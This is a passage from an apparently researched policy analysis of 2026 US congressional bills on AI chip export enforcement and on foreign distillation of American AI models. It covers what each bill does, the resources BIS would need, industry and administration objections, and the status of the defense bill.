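Republican Senators Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott and Democratic Senators Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act on August 5, 2026. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Hagerty's office, says the bill aims to deter foreign actors from stealing the capabilities of American AI models. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) says it would penalize those actors.

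The bill would give the government a way to respond to distillation without stretching trade secret law. It wouldn't make distillers easier to identify, so the government would still rely largely on evidence from their American competitors. A penalty would probably worry a company with foreign customers, such as MiniMax, more than a laboratory that works only in China.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations and protect them from retaliation. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, leads the bill in the Senate, which passed it by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. The final text appears in the Congressional Record (2026). The House received the bill the next day and put it on hold, Congress Docket shows. Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, have introduced a House version, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan House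 Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*.

Paying informants may be the cheapest way to find more violations. Employees can know about violations that compliance staff never see, as some of Cadence's did. The Securities and Exchange Commission's similar program for financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, someone who reported Applied Materials could have received between $25 million and $76 million of its $252 million penalty. But rewards paid out of penalties would do little to expose foreign front companies with nothing to seize, and BIS would need people to read the tips.

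### What the bills leave out

| Bill | Route | Who would enforce it | New staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales to Chinese companies, and foreign rentals in the December version | BIS, with notice to Congress | None in the April text |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Commerce, using companies' checks | None in the June text |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment | Commerce, after talks with allies | None reported |
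| Remote Access Security Act | Rentals | BIS | None reported |
| BLADE Act | Distillation | Federal government, through penalties | None reported |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Any violation, including smuggling | BIS, using informants' tips | Rewards for informants |

None of these bills addresses Chinese companies' recruitment of engineers or American models that anyone can download, and none would write BIS's foundry rule into law. AI OVERWATCH would require a license to send a powerful chip to a Chinese designer, but a foundry would still need BIS's separate checks to discover that its customer was Chinese.

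The bills also give more work to BIS, which says it can't keep up. BIS could manage to review a few dozen H200 licenses for Congress, but it would need far more people to maintain a record of millions of chips and find out why some of them stopped responding. Congress would have to fund more staff through a separate spending bill. Government funding runs out on December 11, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If Congress only extends current budgets, as it often does, BIS would have to start these duties with roughly its 2026 budget.

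### Objections from companies and the administration

Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. Their main argument is still that banning American chips protects Huawei from competition in China. The Business Times considers this the strongest case against the bills and thinks it still holds despite Huang's troubles. The argument is weaker than it was in 2025, though, because Beijing has since kept out most of the licensed H200s.

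Mast answers that advanced chips are the "keystone" of America's advantage and that keeping them from China would extend its lead, according to a June report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) reposted. Banks answers instead that his bill only writes Trump's existing restrictions into law. That is true of the ban on Blackwell chips, but the bill also adds a duty to show Congress each license in advance, which no administration would impose on itself.

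Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, objected to including chip measures in the defense bill, arguing that they should be left out to avoid harming the industry. Members do get little chance to vote on a single provision in a bill thousands of pages long. But the House committee had debated and approved versions of all three bills separately, which is more scrutiny than many attachments get.

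The administration hadn't taken a public position on the bills by mid-July. It has reason to dislike them, because it has used export controls to bargain with Beijing, including the Affiliates Rule and the controls on chip-design software. Officials couldn't trade away a ban written into law, which is why most of the sponsors want one.

### Where the defense bill stands

The House narrowly passed its defense bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22, 2026. A Senate attempt to begin debate had failed on July 14, when Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Leaders then worked out a combined package in private. The last approval the three chip bills needed was from Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, who gave it on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang.

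People involved in the talks told Eastland that the final text could appear within days. Both chambers must still pass it, and lawmakers are fighting over other parts, including closer military cooperation with Israel. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. His estimate now looks low, because Scott's approval removed the last known obstacle inside Congress.

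Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Trump probably will sign it, but he vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him with large majorities from both parties. This year's House bill passed mostly on Republican votes, so an override would require many more Democrats to support the final version. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that isn't law by then, including BLADE and the rewards for informants, will have to be reintroduced.
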